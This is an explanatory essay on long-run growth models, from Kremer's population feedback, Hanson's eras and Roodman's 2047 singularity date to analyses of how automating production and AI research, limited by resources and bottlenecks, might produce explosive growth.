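A rising growth rate does not prove that population caused it, so Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with each other. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If population density was the same everywhere at first, larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then Australia.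 The Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so Kremer put the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

The order fits the model, but these are only five cases, and the regions differed in more than size. For example, the Old World had most of the large animals that people could domesticate. The numbers fit less well than the order. To match the Old World's population density in 1500, Kremer had to assume that ideas raised population more than six times as fast as his worldwide rule implies. Even then, the model predicted less than a sixth of the density that he reports for the Americas.

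### Why the loop stopped

Gibbs reports that von Foerster and his colleagues wrote of our great-great-grandchildren that "they will be squeezed to death". Kremer's fuller model predicts a milder outcome. There is a limit to how fast population can grow, because people can have only so many children and need years to raise them. As the number of inventors rises, technology eventually improves faster than births can keep up with, and income per person starts to climb above subsistence.

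At first, higher income makes population grow faster because fewer people die young. Beyond some level, it slows population growth. Parents' time becomes more valuable, women can earn more outside the home, and families spend more on educating each child, so they have fewer children. The loop between output and population thus ended because it had made people rich enough for this to happen. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. Under Kremer's rule, today's population of 8.2 billion would be growing by 4.3 per cent a year.

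Growth in income per person did not accelerate in the same way after the loop broke. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports that it has been roughly constant for 150 years in the countries with the most advanced technology. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, say the technology driving this growth improves by about 2 per cent a year. They call constant exponential growth a recent historical anomaly, although most growth theory treats it as normal.

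Davidson uses the change in birth rates to explain both the long acceleration in growth and its end. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he argues that the most plausible models have diminishing returns to research. In these models, as in Jones's equation, steady growth requires more and more researchers, so they give no reason to expect growth to have sped up since 1880. But if more output again led to more people, the same models would predict faster-than-exponential growth.

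The number of researchers kept rising because countries moved more of their people into research. But that source of growth has a limit, since the share of people in research cannot exceed 100 per cent.

### Hanson's separate eras

Hanson interprets the same history as a few long periods of exponential growth separated by fairly abrupt jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. His preferred model has three eras, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. He gave the same account, with slightly different figures, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008).

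| Era | Doubling time in the 2000 version | Doubling time in the 2008 article |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years |
| Possible next era | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | a week to a month |

The two figures for industry differ because the economy had reached a pace of roughly 15 years, while the model predicts 6.3 years once the slow change from farming to industry is complete.

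Hanson's model fits much better than a single accelerating curve. Its average error is 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best simple curve of von Foerster's kind, which reaches infinity in 2004. But Hanson's model would be expected to fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and the simple curve has only two or three.

Hanson forecast the next era by assuming that the next jump would resemble earlier ones. In the 2008 article, he says that growth sped up by a factor of 60 to 250 each time, and he concludes that the economy might soon double every week to every month. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives a range of about three weeks to three months. His range follows only from a starting doubling time of 6.3 years, a pace that world output has never reached. He thought machines able to do most human mental work were the most likely cause of such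 a jump.

Hanson's forecast is based on two jumps in the human economy, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. In his preferred model, the second was not half complete until 2020. He adds a third by counting the growth of animal brains before humans, although brain size is not economic output. With so few cases, the result depends heavily on the choice of model. When he described history with four eras instead of three, the possible doubling times ranged from 2.6 weeks to four years. In an earlier announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), his range was one month to four years.

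The date is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting had, Hanson's preferred model gave 1976 and 1996 as possible dates for the next jump, and both had already passed. Comparison with the era of brain growth gave 2072. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson says history only "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

Output can still become infinite in a finite time if growth is divided into separate eras. Suppose each era lasts for ten doublings and grows a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the industrial era lasts 150 years, the next lasts 18 months, the one after that five and a half days, and the one after that 79 minutes. Infinitely many eras would fit into less than 152 years. Hanson expected physical limits to stop the sequence after a few decades at most.

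### Roodman's date of 2047

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) returned to a single accelerating curve but added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, that push output up or down. Each shock affects all later growth because the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He found p to be about 1.55, so doubling output raises the percentage growth rate by about 46 per cent.

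Chance greatly affects the results of this model, which Roodman ran many times from the same starting point in 10,000 BC. In one of the first 20 simulated histories, output became infinite by 3000 BC, and in others it had not done so by AD 5000. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the probability that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69. This estimate accounts for random shocks and errors in fitting the curve, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

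Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and in similar tests output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. All four observations since 1990 were unusually low relative to the predictions. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly, but it underestimates growth during the industrial revolution and overestimates recent growth.

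The recent error would be expected after the fall in birth rates. Roodman's equation contains only output, so in it a dollar of output in 2019 contributes as much to future growth as it did when extra output supported a larger population. According to Davidson, the equation gives a 50 per cent chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043.

Roodman does not expect infinite output, because the time inventions take to spread is enough to rule it out. When his model included natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output shot up and then collapsed. He takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could boom or crash. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), he again gets a median date of 2047. He contrasts this with the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a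 year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up.

### What the early data can't settle

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the historical estimates and found little support for a long, smooth acceleration. He agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thinks the evidence fits a single change at that time at least as well as it fits a trend going back to the first farmers. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The better-founded data sets, some of them archaeological, were if anything slightly inconsistent with smooth acceleration.

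The apparent early acceleration in Kremer's data depends on his estimate of the population in AD 1. By his main estimates, population grew by 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061 per cent a year from then until 1500. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of his figure of 170 million, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 per cent, which would mean that growth slowed. Other estimates he lists for around that date range from 133 to 300 million.

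Garfinkel also doubts the explanation. He thinks Kremer's model probably exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times, and that it may no longer predict faster-than-exponential growth if a key number is estimated from more recent data. Estimates of r depend heavily on the method. Kremer compared productivity growth of 2 per cent a year with population growth of 1 per cent, which implies an r of 2. Bloom and his colleagues used research effort instead of population and got 0.32.

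Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data but not the conclusion. He replied that without the doubtful figures, one should default to the simpler theory, which he considers to be steady acceleration with random shocks rather than three eras with separate growth rates. He also pointed out that growth kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better, and that three exponentials fit this period very poorly. However, a single slow transition from farming to industry could produce the same pattern.

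Roodman, in his reply to Garfinkel, argued that much of the criticism was too narrow, because any p above 1 gives faster-than-exponential growth, even if Kremer's p of 2 is wrong. He conceded that growth may well have accelerated in bursts, and that the bursts may all be in the past. He also noted that nobody has a simple theory of why growth should come in separate eras, whereas the population loop explains a smooth acceleration. Hanson himself, in *Testing My Growth Model*, calls the data on hunting and early farming poor.

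Economic history therefore offers a well-understood mechanism for faster-than-exponential growth and one well-documented acceleration, which lasted from about 1500 until the 1960s or 1970s and may or may not have been part of a much longer one. We can't infer from either whether machines could replace people in the loop. Children fed by better harvests grew up able to do almost any work their parents did, and machines would have to match that breadth before extra output could again multiply the whole workforce.

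## When more output buys more machines

In Kremer's model, extra food led to extra workers because families raised more children. Factories could also turn extra output into extra workers if machines could do people's work. Higher output would pay for more machines, which would raise output again, without the twenty-year wait for a child to grow up. Companies have always spent part of their income on equipment, so part of this loop already exists. It has not led to runaway growth so far because new machines also need people to work with them.

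### Why a shortage of workers slows investment

A standard growth model writes output as

Y = A·K^0.4·L^0.6

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and tools), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponents are elasticities that roughly match the shares of income going to owners of capital and to workers. Doubling capital with the same number of workers raises output by only 32 per cent.

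Suppose a country invests a quarter of its output, and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year. Capital builds up until it equals five years' output. At that point, all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops. If the country invested half its output instead, output would end up 59 per cent higher, but growth would stop again unless the workforce kept growing or technology kept improving.

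If machines can do all the work, the equation becomes

Y = A·K

and A is now the yearly output from one unit of capital. Trammell and Korinek describe it as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. When people invest a share s of output and a share d of the capital wears out, capital and output both grow at the rate s·A − d. If A is 1, s is one half and d is 5 per cent, that is 45 per cent a year, or a doubling about every 18 months.

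This growth is much faster than that of any economy in history, but it is still exponential. A thousand machines grow by the same percentage as a million, because copying machines does not make them better at copying. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if technology also raises A. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the robots double in number one year and triple the next.

Full automation would eventually pay even if robots never became cheaper, as long as wages kept rising. A robot that could do any job but cost a million dollars a year to own and run would not replace anyone who earns $50,000. If that wage rose by 2 per cent a year, it would match the robot's cost after about 150 years. The argument makes full automation likely at some point if such a robot is possible, but it gives no reason to expect it soon.

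### Hanson's machine intelligence

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* was an early attempt to quantify this change. His model has people, computers and other capital. At first, computers help workers but are too expensive to replace them. Once computers are cheap enough, they can also take over human jobs, and their owners can build as many as they like.

Growth in this model is

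(technology growth + labour weight × population growth + computer weight × fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − capital weight − computer weight)

Each weight is the elasticity of output with respect to that input. Hanson assumed weights of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for capital and 0.02 for computers. Technology improves by 1 per cent a year, population grows by 1.5 per cent, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35 per cent a year. When machines replace workers, the labour weight of 0.25 moves to computers:

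- Before: (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 35) ÷ 0.48 ≈ 4.3 per cent a year, a doubling in 16 years.
- After: (1 + 0.27 × 35) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 45 per cent a year, a doubling in 18 months.

About nine-tenths of the second growth rate comes from the falling price of computers. If prices halved every two and a half years, which is closer to the recent pace for AI chips, the economy would double in a little under two years. If computer prices stopped falling, growth would be only 4.3 per cent a year even with machines in every job.

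That last result differs from the one for Y = A·K, where copying existing machines is enough for fast growth, because Hanson's weights add up to only 0.77. Doubling every input therefore raises output by just 71 per cent. He chose diminishing returns to rule out faster-than-exponential growth and keep his estimates conservative. If all the weights are a fifth higher, the doubling time falls below six months.

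Hanson also considered jobs in which customers insist on being served by a person. If these jobs keep a weight of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

In another variation, technology improves with experience, so producing more makes both goods and computers cheaper. The model reproduces the familiar 16-year doubling time when labour has a weight of 0.25. Lowering that weight to 0.241 cuts the doubling time to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model has no steady growth rate and growth keeps accelerating. Shifting 1 per cent of output from people to machines should not have so large an effect, so this version is much too sensitive to use for forecasting. It does show that the growth rate depends heavily on whether technology improves by itself or because of growth.

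### Automating production or research

Trammell and Korinek compare what happens when machines take over production, research or both. In their main results below, r is again the returns to research.

| What machines do | Long-run growth in the model |
|---|---|
| All production, with fixed technology | exponential, but much faster than now |
| All production, with technology improving at a steady rate | faster than exponential, but finite at every date |
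| All research, with r below 1 | no explosion, and lasting growth still needs a growing population |
| All research, with r above 1 | infinite at a finite date |
| All production and all research | infinite at a finite date, even if ideas get harder to find |

Automating production raises growth more reliably than automating research, because it directly removes the shortage of workers. If machines do only the research, people still have to make the goods, including the computers that the digital researchers run on. Better technology makes those people more productive, but with an economy-wide r of about a third, it doesn't improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research would then raise long-run growth in output per person from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a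 year if population grew by 1 per cent.

There could still be a large temporary surge. By one calculation, which uses Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation a brain does, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The number of researchers those chips could support had been doubling every ten months. During such a surge, digital researchers might invent the robots that automate production, which would make the acceleration last.

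Two of their reasons for doubting that automated research would have much effect do not involve r. The first is that research may depend on information that only real economic activity produces, such as records of how people do their jobs. Even a large number of brilliant digital researchers would then have to wait for the economy to generate more of it. The second is that an inventor profits only until someone invents something better. If inventions arrived faster and faster, each would earn money for less time, and companies might fund fewer of them.

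Economic data up to 2025 show little sign of the change. Trammell and Korinek report that growth was not rising, that computers' share of capital was not growing rapidly, and that machines and workers were still complements. But these figures would give little warning of an acceleration that began inside research.

### Four feedback loops in one condition

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the economic loop with loops in research. Their model allows machines to do part of the work in each of four sectors: software research, chip research, research on general technology (G) and the production of final output (Y). Growth is faster than exponential if

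f_Y + r_S·f_S + r_H·f_H + r_G·f_G/0.6 > 1

Each f is the fraction of a sector's tasks that machines do, or its automation share. S stands for software and H for hardware. Based on the estimates already described, r is taken to be about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general technology.

The condition measures how much new digital labour a given amount of digital labour creates. Suppose the supply of digital labour rises by 1 per cent, and follow the effects through each sector:

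- Software research effort rises by f_S per cent. Programs become r_S·f_S per cent more efficient, so the same chips run that many more digital workers.
- Chip research effort rises by f_H per cent, and a dollar eventually buys r_H·f_H per cent more computation.
- General technology improves by r_G·f_G per cent and raises output by the same percentage. The extra output pays for more capital, which raises output by a further 0.4 times as much, then 0.16 times and so on. The total is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times the original gain.
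- Final production rises by 0.6·f_Y per cent at first, and by f_Y per cent after the extra output has paid for more capital.

The economy spends part of its extra output on chips, so digital labour rises by the sum of all four terms. If that sum is above 1 per cent, each round of the loop adds more than the last.

Y = A·K is the special case in which machines do all production and no research, so the sum is exactly 1 and growth is exponential. Any automation of research then raises the sum above 1, which agrees with the last row of Trammell and Korinek's results. Automating all general research and nothing else gives a sum of only 0.53.

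The table lists several other cases, with the dates at which output becomes infinite in the simulations by Davidson and colleagues.

| Share of tasks that machines do | Sum of the four terms | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All of software research, nothing elsewhere | 1.00 | none, on the threshold |
| 20 per cent of chip research, nothing elsewhere | 1.00 | none, on the threshold |
| 13 per cent in every sector | about 1.00 | none, on the threshold |
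| 15 per cent in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 years |
| 20 per cent in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 years |
| All of software research, 5 per cent elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 years |

The last case reaches infinity soonest, even though its sum is lower than that of the case above it. The sum determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on how long each loop takes. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, improving far faster than chips or general technology, so a loop that runs mainly through software probably accelerates growth sooner.

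The threshold is as low as 13 per cent mainly because of chip research. When automation is equal everywhere, the threshold is 1/7.53, and chips contribute 5 of the 7.53. Final production and general technology, the terms that involve the wider economy, contribute 1.53. Without those two terms, the threshold would be about 17 per cent. With them included, but with r for chips at 1 instead of 5, it would be 28 per cent.

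An r of 5 comes from more than four decades of shrinking transistors. If transistors can't shrink much further, future chip research will probably have lower returns. The history of chip design also gives some reason to doubt the 20 per cent threshold. Software has done much of the layout and checking of circuits for decades, yet progress in chips stayed exponential. Either those tasks made up much less than a fifth of the research, or the threshold for an explosion is set too low.

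The need for experiments also weakens the software result. Suppose that compute for experiments makes up two-thirds of software research effort, the weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to compute. Better software then provides more automated researchers but no more chips for their experiments. Software's contribution to the sum falls from 1 to 0.6, and the total with 5 per cent automation elsewhere falls from 1.33 to 0.93, just below the threshold. Automation elsewhere would have to exceed about 6 per cent to cross it. The economic loop helps because growing output can buy more chips for experiments.

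The simulations make several assumptions that bring the singularity closer. They leave out bottlenecks, though Davidson and colleagues find that these do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. They also assume unrealistically high rates of investment, constant values of r, and no minimum time for building a factory or finishing a training run. The dates of six, nine and 16 years are therefore useful for comparing cases but are poor forecasts. Unlike the dates, the condition for acceleration doesn't depend on what share of its output the economy invests, provided that investment keeps pace with output.

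### Land and other fixed resources

Factories can make more machines, but they can't make more land. In the usual way of including land, it earns a constant share of income however much capital there is. If machines do all the work, output is

Y = A·K^(1−φ)·T^φ

where T is the fixed amount of land and φ is its share. Copying machines is then no longer enough for lasting growth, because each new machine has less land to work with. Output grows in the long run at the rate of technological progress divided by φ.

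According to Trammell and Korinek, natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, and their share is not noticeably rising. If φ is 5 per cent and technology improves by 1 per cent a year, output grows by 20 per cent a year. Today, with capital's weight at about a third, the same technological progress yields growth of 1.5 per cent. In this case, land turns an explosion into steady growth that is still 13 times as fast as today's 1.5 per cent.

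Davidson and colleagues also consider fixed inputs with a 10 per cent share. If automation is equal everywhere and the fixed inputs reduce the weights of labour and capital in proportion, the threshold rises from 13.3 to about 13.6 per cent. The rise is small, again because chips and software supply most of the sum, and in the model neither kind of research uses land. The next table extends the calculation to larger shares and to a world in which chips have stopped improving.

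| Share of fixed inputs | Threshold with r of 5 for chips | Threshold with no further progress in chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 13.6 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 14.8 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 15.8 per cent | 76 per cent |

The first column of thresholds is hard to believe. Even if land and minerals took all of the economy's income, machines would need to do only 16 per cent of the work for growth to explode. The threshold is this low because the model assumes chips can become more efficient without limit. Real chips need power and metals, and physics limits how much computation a joule can support. Once chips approach those limits, the second column is the better guide, and scarce resources make a large difference.

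The share of fixed inputs may not stay at 10 per cent either. It stays constant only if other inputs can replace resources equally well at every scale. Suppose instead that resources start with a 5 per cent share and that the elasticity of substitution between resources and everything else is 0.5, which makes them complements.

| Growth in all other inputs | Output with a constant resource share | Output with complements | Resource share with complements |
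|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8.9 times | 6.9 times | 34 per cent |
| 100 times | 79 times | 17 times | 84 per cent |
| 1,000 times | 708 times | 19.6 times | 98 per cent |
| No limit | no limit | 20 times | 100 per cent |

The two cases differ little over the first tenfold increase, so we can't tell from today's small resource share which is right. After that, complements cap output at 20 times its starting level, or a little over four doublings. Further growth would need technology that gets more from each tonne or joule. Trammell and Korinek show that if r is below 1, growth could eventually slow down even with all production and research automated. They still expect a substantial period of acceleration first, because the slowdown begins only after the resource share has risen a great deal. They note that energy is a poor substitute for other inputs over short periods but a better one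 over longer periods, when companies have time to replace their equipment, though they would have little time in an economy that doubled every year.

### Metals, fuel and waste heat

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that minerals would not prevent a large expansion. Mining is about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, part of a longer series of essays that examines individual materials, he finds iron and aluminium plentiful enough for an economy ten times the size of today's.

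Copper would be harder to supply. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would mean mining about as much again as people have ever mined. Ore now contains about 0.5 per cent copper. Binder estimates that this would fall to about 0.25 per cent for an economy five times as large and 0.15 per cent for one ten times as large, and that in the larger economy mining a tonne of copper would take more than three times as much capital as it does now. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of in separate ore minerals, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, but wires and motors would have to be somewhat larger.

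Oil would run out sooner. Humanity has already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and Binder calculates that the remaining 1,500 billion barrels would not be enough to build an economy five times as large. Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large, and coal for longer, but burning them on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace fossil fuels, but they need more capital to supply the same energy, so Binder expects an economy that runs on them to take closer to two years than one to double.

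Sunlight sets a much higher limit. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than a five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface, so energy use could double about 12 times before reaching that limit. At historical growth rates, energy use would pass the total sunlight reaching the Earth in about 400 years, according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. If energy use doubled every year, it would take 13 years.

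Heat would become a problem before then if the energy came from nuclear or fossil fuels. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose it only by radiating it into space. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts. If energy use rose 60-fold, waste heat would be about 1 per cent of the absorbed sunlight. The Earth would have to warm by about 0.6 °C to radiate it away, not counting feedback from clouds or water vapour. A thousandfold rise, which would take ten years if energy use doubled annually, would warm it by about 10 °C. Solar panels add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway.

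None of these limits would stop the first two or three doublings, but copper and oil would start to matter soon afterwards. A tenfold increase in physical output therefore seems possible with known resources, but a ten-thousandfold increase on Earth is not possible unless machines can produce far more from each unit of energy. Calculations and software can grow without a matching increase in physical output, so the efficiency of computers and the value of what people buy could keep rising for longer.

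### How fast factories could copy themselves

In Y = A·K, the speed of growth depends on how quickly machines can reproduce themselves and everything they need. A robot factory also needs steel, electricity, mines and trucks, so the time it takes to build one robot is a poor guide to how fast the economy can grow. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder uses American government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. Binder then applies a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast the whole system could expand with the production methods of 2017 if robots and computers replaced the workers.

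| Assumption | Factories running as in a national emergency | Factories running all 168 hours of the week |
|---|---|---|
| All output goes into growth | doubles in 1.2 years | doubles in 9 months |
| People also consume part of the output | doubles in 2.2 years | doubles in 1.2 years |

These figures account for costlier mining and for delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. They assume a robot body costs $30,000. At $30 an hour, a robot working around the clock would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy could still double in a little over two years at today's operating hours, because most of the capital is ordinary machinery and buildings.

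The calculation describes an economy that already makes the goods it needs to grow. Today's economy produces many meals, haircuts and cars but few machine tools, so it would have to build up heavy industry first. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that energy production could not double in the first two years after full automation, even if all output beyond present consumption went into growth. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in the next two, so a fully automated economy might have four times today's electricity after six years. The simulation that reaches a singularity in six years, with only 5 per cent of the work outside software automated, does not include these delays.

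Growth also needs somebody to want the extra machines. Readers of Binder's series asked who would buy a new car every other day. Binder replied, in part, that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Competition between countries might also drive investment. If one country reinvests everything and grows at a continuous rate of 80 per cent a year, while a rival that started at the same size reinvests half, the first country has about twice the rival's productive capacity after two years. But governments that feared the consequences could agree to limit investment, and people who have become very rich may prefer to spend.

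Davidson and Hadshar (2025) start from similar figures in *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect growth in physical industry to begin after AI has transformed research and to proceed more slowly. In their first stage, AI directs human workers. They guess, using round numbers, that this could raise physical output about tenfold by making workers twice as productive and firms three times as well run, and by doubling the number of people in manual work. Tripling output through better management seems especially optimistic, since managers can't make a furnace or a crop work three times as fast. Next come robot factories that at first copy themselves about once a year, followed by much smaller and faster machines. With constant technology the growth rate would stay constant, but Davidson and Hadshar think better technology could eventually shorten the doubling time to days or weeks.

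In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder finds ways for the economy to grow faster without assuming new inventions. He removes the offices, canteens and personnel departments that exist only for human workers, and replaces durable equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. He also brings back some production methods from as early as 1947, which used more workers and less machinery. Labour-saving machinery made sense when wages were high, but it increased the capital needed for each unit of output, and an economy that copies itself has to reproduce all that capital. His central estimate is that such an economy would double every four to eight months.

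At that speed, the time between starting a machine and using it matters more than before. If one machine makes A machines a year and each takes τ years to enter service, the growth rate g satisfies

g = A·e^(−g·τ)

The table shows what a delay of six months does.

| Machines built per machine per year | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 11.8 months |
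| 10 | 25 days | 3.1 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 1.5 months |

With the delay, making machines a hundred times as productive speeds up growth only about eightfold. For output to double every few days, new factories would have to be built and fully running within days. Energy can impose a similar delay, because solar panels take time to return the energy used to make them. If they take a year, and all their output goes into making more panels, solar power can't double faster than about every eight months. Other energy sources could speed up the early stages, but sustaining faster growth would require panels that return their energy sooner.

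Even the slower estimates, with a doubling every one or two years, are at least ten times the pace of the present economy. They depend much more on full automation than on any particular mineral or machine. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but very little about how likely it was. Binder argues that economists who forecast only a few extra percentage points of growth are implicitly predicting that machines will not take over all physical production.

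## Work that machines do not do, and its hold on total output

Many economists expect people to keep doing some work, and argue that even a small amount of it can hold back everything else. For example, Charles Jones, who proposed the research equation, points out that a desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which quotes him, notes that the American economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

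### Two tasks that cannot replace each other

Suppose that a house takes two tasks, design and construction, which start with equal weight. The number of houses is

Y = (½·D^ρ + ½·C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here D is the amount of design, C is the amount of construction and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. Both amounts start at 1, so Y is 1 as well. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

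Y = 2 / (1/D + 1/C)

If software raises D to 1,000 while C stays at 1, output is 2/(0.001 + 1), or 1.998. The thousandfold improvement in design only about doubles output, and unlimited design would add another 0.1 per cent. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by 35 per cent. With σ at 1 it would rise about 32-fold, and with σ at 2 about 266-fold, so the result depends almost entirely on how well one task can substitute for the other.

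Design also becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls from a half to 0.1 per cent. The same has happened to computers, to a lesser degree. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that information technology earned about 3.7 per cent of American business income before the dot-com boom, 4.3 per cent at its height and 3.0 per cent recently. The share fell while computing power grew enormously, as one would expect of complements. It fell much less than design's share does in the example because computers kept taking over new tasks.

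The example assumes that architects replaced by software do not move to other work. If they can work as builders, construction doubles and output rises fourfold instead of twofold. Jones and Tonetti make the same assumption when they estimate the effect of machines doing unlimited amounts of cognitive work, which makes up half of all paid work and earns about a third of national income. With σ at 0.3, their formula gives a 19 per cent gain in output (they report 18). If the displaced workers moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the gain would be about 48 per cent, which is still small given that cognitive work would be unlimited.

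### Steady growth with almost everything automated

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, such as many services, take up a growing share, a pattern now called Baumol's cost disease. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies the idea to AI. In its model, output requires many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Machines do a fraction f of the tasks, called the automation share, and people do the rest.

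However productive the machines become, output per worker cannot exceed a ceiling proportional to

(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, halving the share of tasks that people do raises the ceiling on output fourfold. The ceiling doubles once because people do half as many tasks, and again because each of those tasks has twice as many workers.

If machines take over the same fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling rises by x/(1 − σ) a year. For example, when σ is 0.5, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 2 per cent a year. This can continue indefinitely, because there is always some human work left to automate. In the example that Aghion and colleagues simulate, the owners of machines end up with about a third of income and workers get the other two-thirds, even though the share of tasks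 that workers do shrinks towards zero.

In the model, two centuries of automation can therefore produce ordinary exponential growth. The model also suggests that automation may have kept growth from slowing down. Aghion and colleagues show that the same mechanism can prevent explosive growth when machines automate research, if some steps in producing ideas still need people.

### Hanson's investment model

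Hanson reached a similar conclusion in 1998 by asking what return would persuade people to invest enough. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* he assumes that savers want a return of about 3 per cent a year for waiting, plus one percentage point for each point of annual growth in consumption per person. If consumption per person grows by 2 per cent a year, investments must therefore return about 5 per cent, and if it grows by 40 per cent, they must return about 43 per cent.

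Growth depends on the return on the worst project that anyone undertakes. Investors add projects until the last one barely pays, and Hanson argues that competition lowers the returns on better projects to the same level. If everyone can see that a new kind of car will be very profitable in ten years, rival companies will start sooner, when it is only just worth doing, and so compete away the extra profit. A technology that greatly improves a moderate number of projects might then have no effect on growth; to raise growth, it has to improve almost every form of capital.

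Bottlenecks make faster-than-exponential growth hard to achieve. Hanson lists land, raw materials, energy, specialised labour, waste disposal, legal judgements and regulatory approval among the inputs that most production needs. He says even free electricity generation would do little at first, because most of what consumers pay for electricity covers its delivery.

His equations allow very fast growth under three conditions:

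- Investments on balance benefit people other than the investor, for instance because others can copy an invention.
- The share of capital that people use to make more capital comes very close to the share of an investment's return that the investor keeps.
- The return on the worst project becomes very large.

Hanson's savings fraction, z, is the first share in the second condition divided by the other. With his figures of 3 per cent for impatience and 1.4 per cent for population growth, total consumption grows by 1.6 × z/(1 − z) per cent a year.

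| Savings fraction | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| 68 per cent (Hanson's estimate for 1995) | 3.4 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 158 per cent |

Growth stays modest through most of the rise in the savings fraction, then increases steeply. Hanson estimated that the fraction was 13 per cent in 1750, 34 per cent in 1825, 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995. At the pace of 1905 to 1995, it would reach 100 per cent around 2155, and he tentatively put the change near 2150. This extrapolates from four estimates, the first of which he called very crude. He considered such a singularity "possible, though not obvious".

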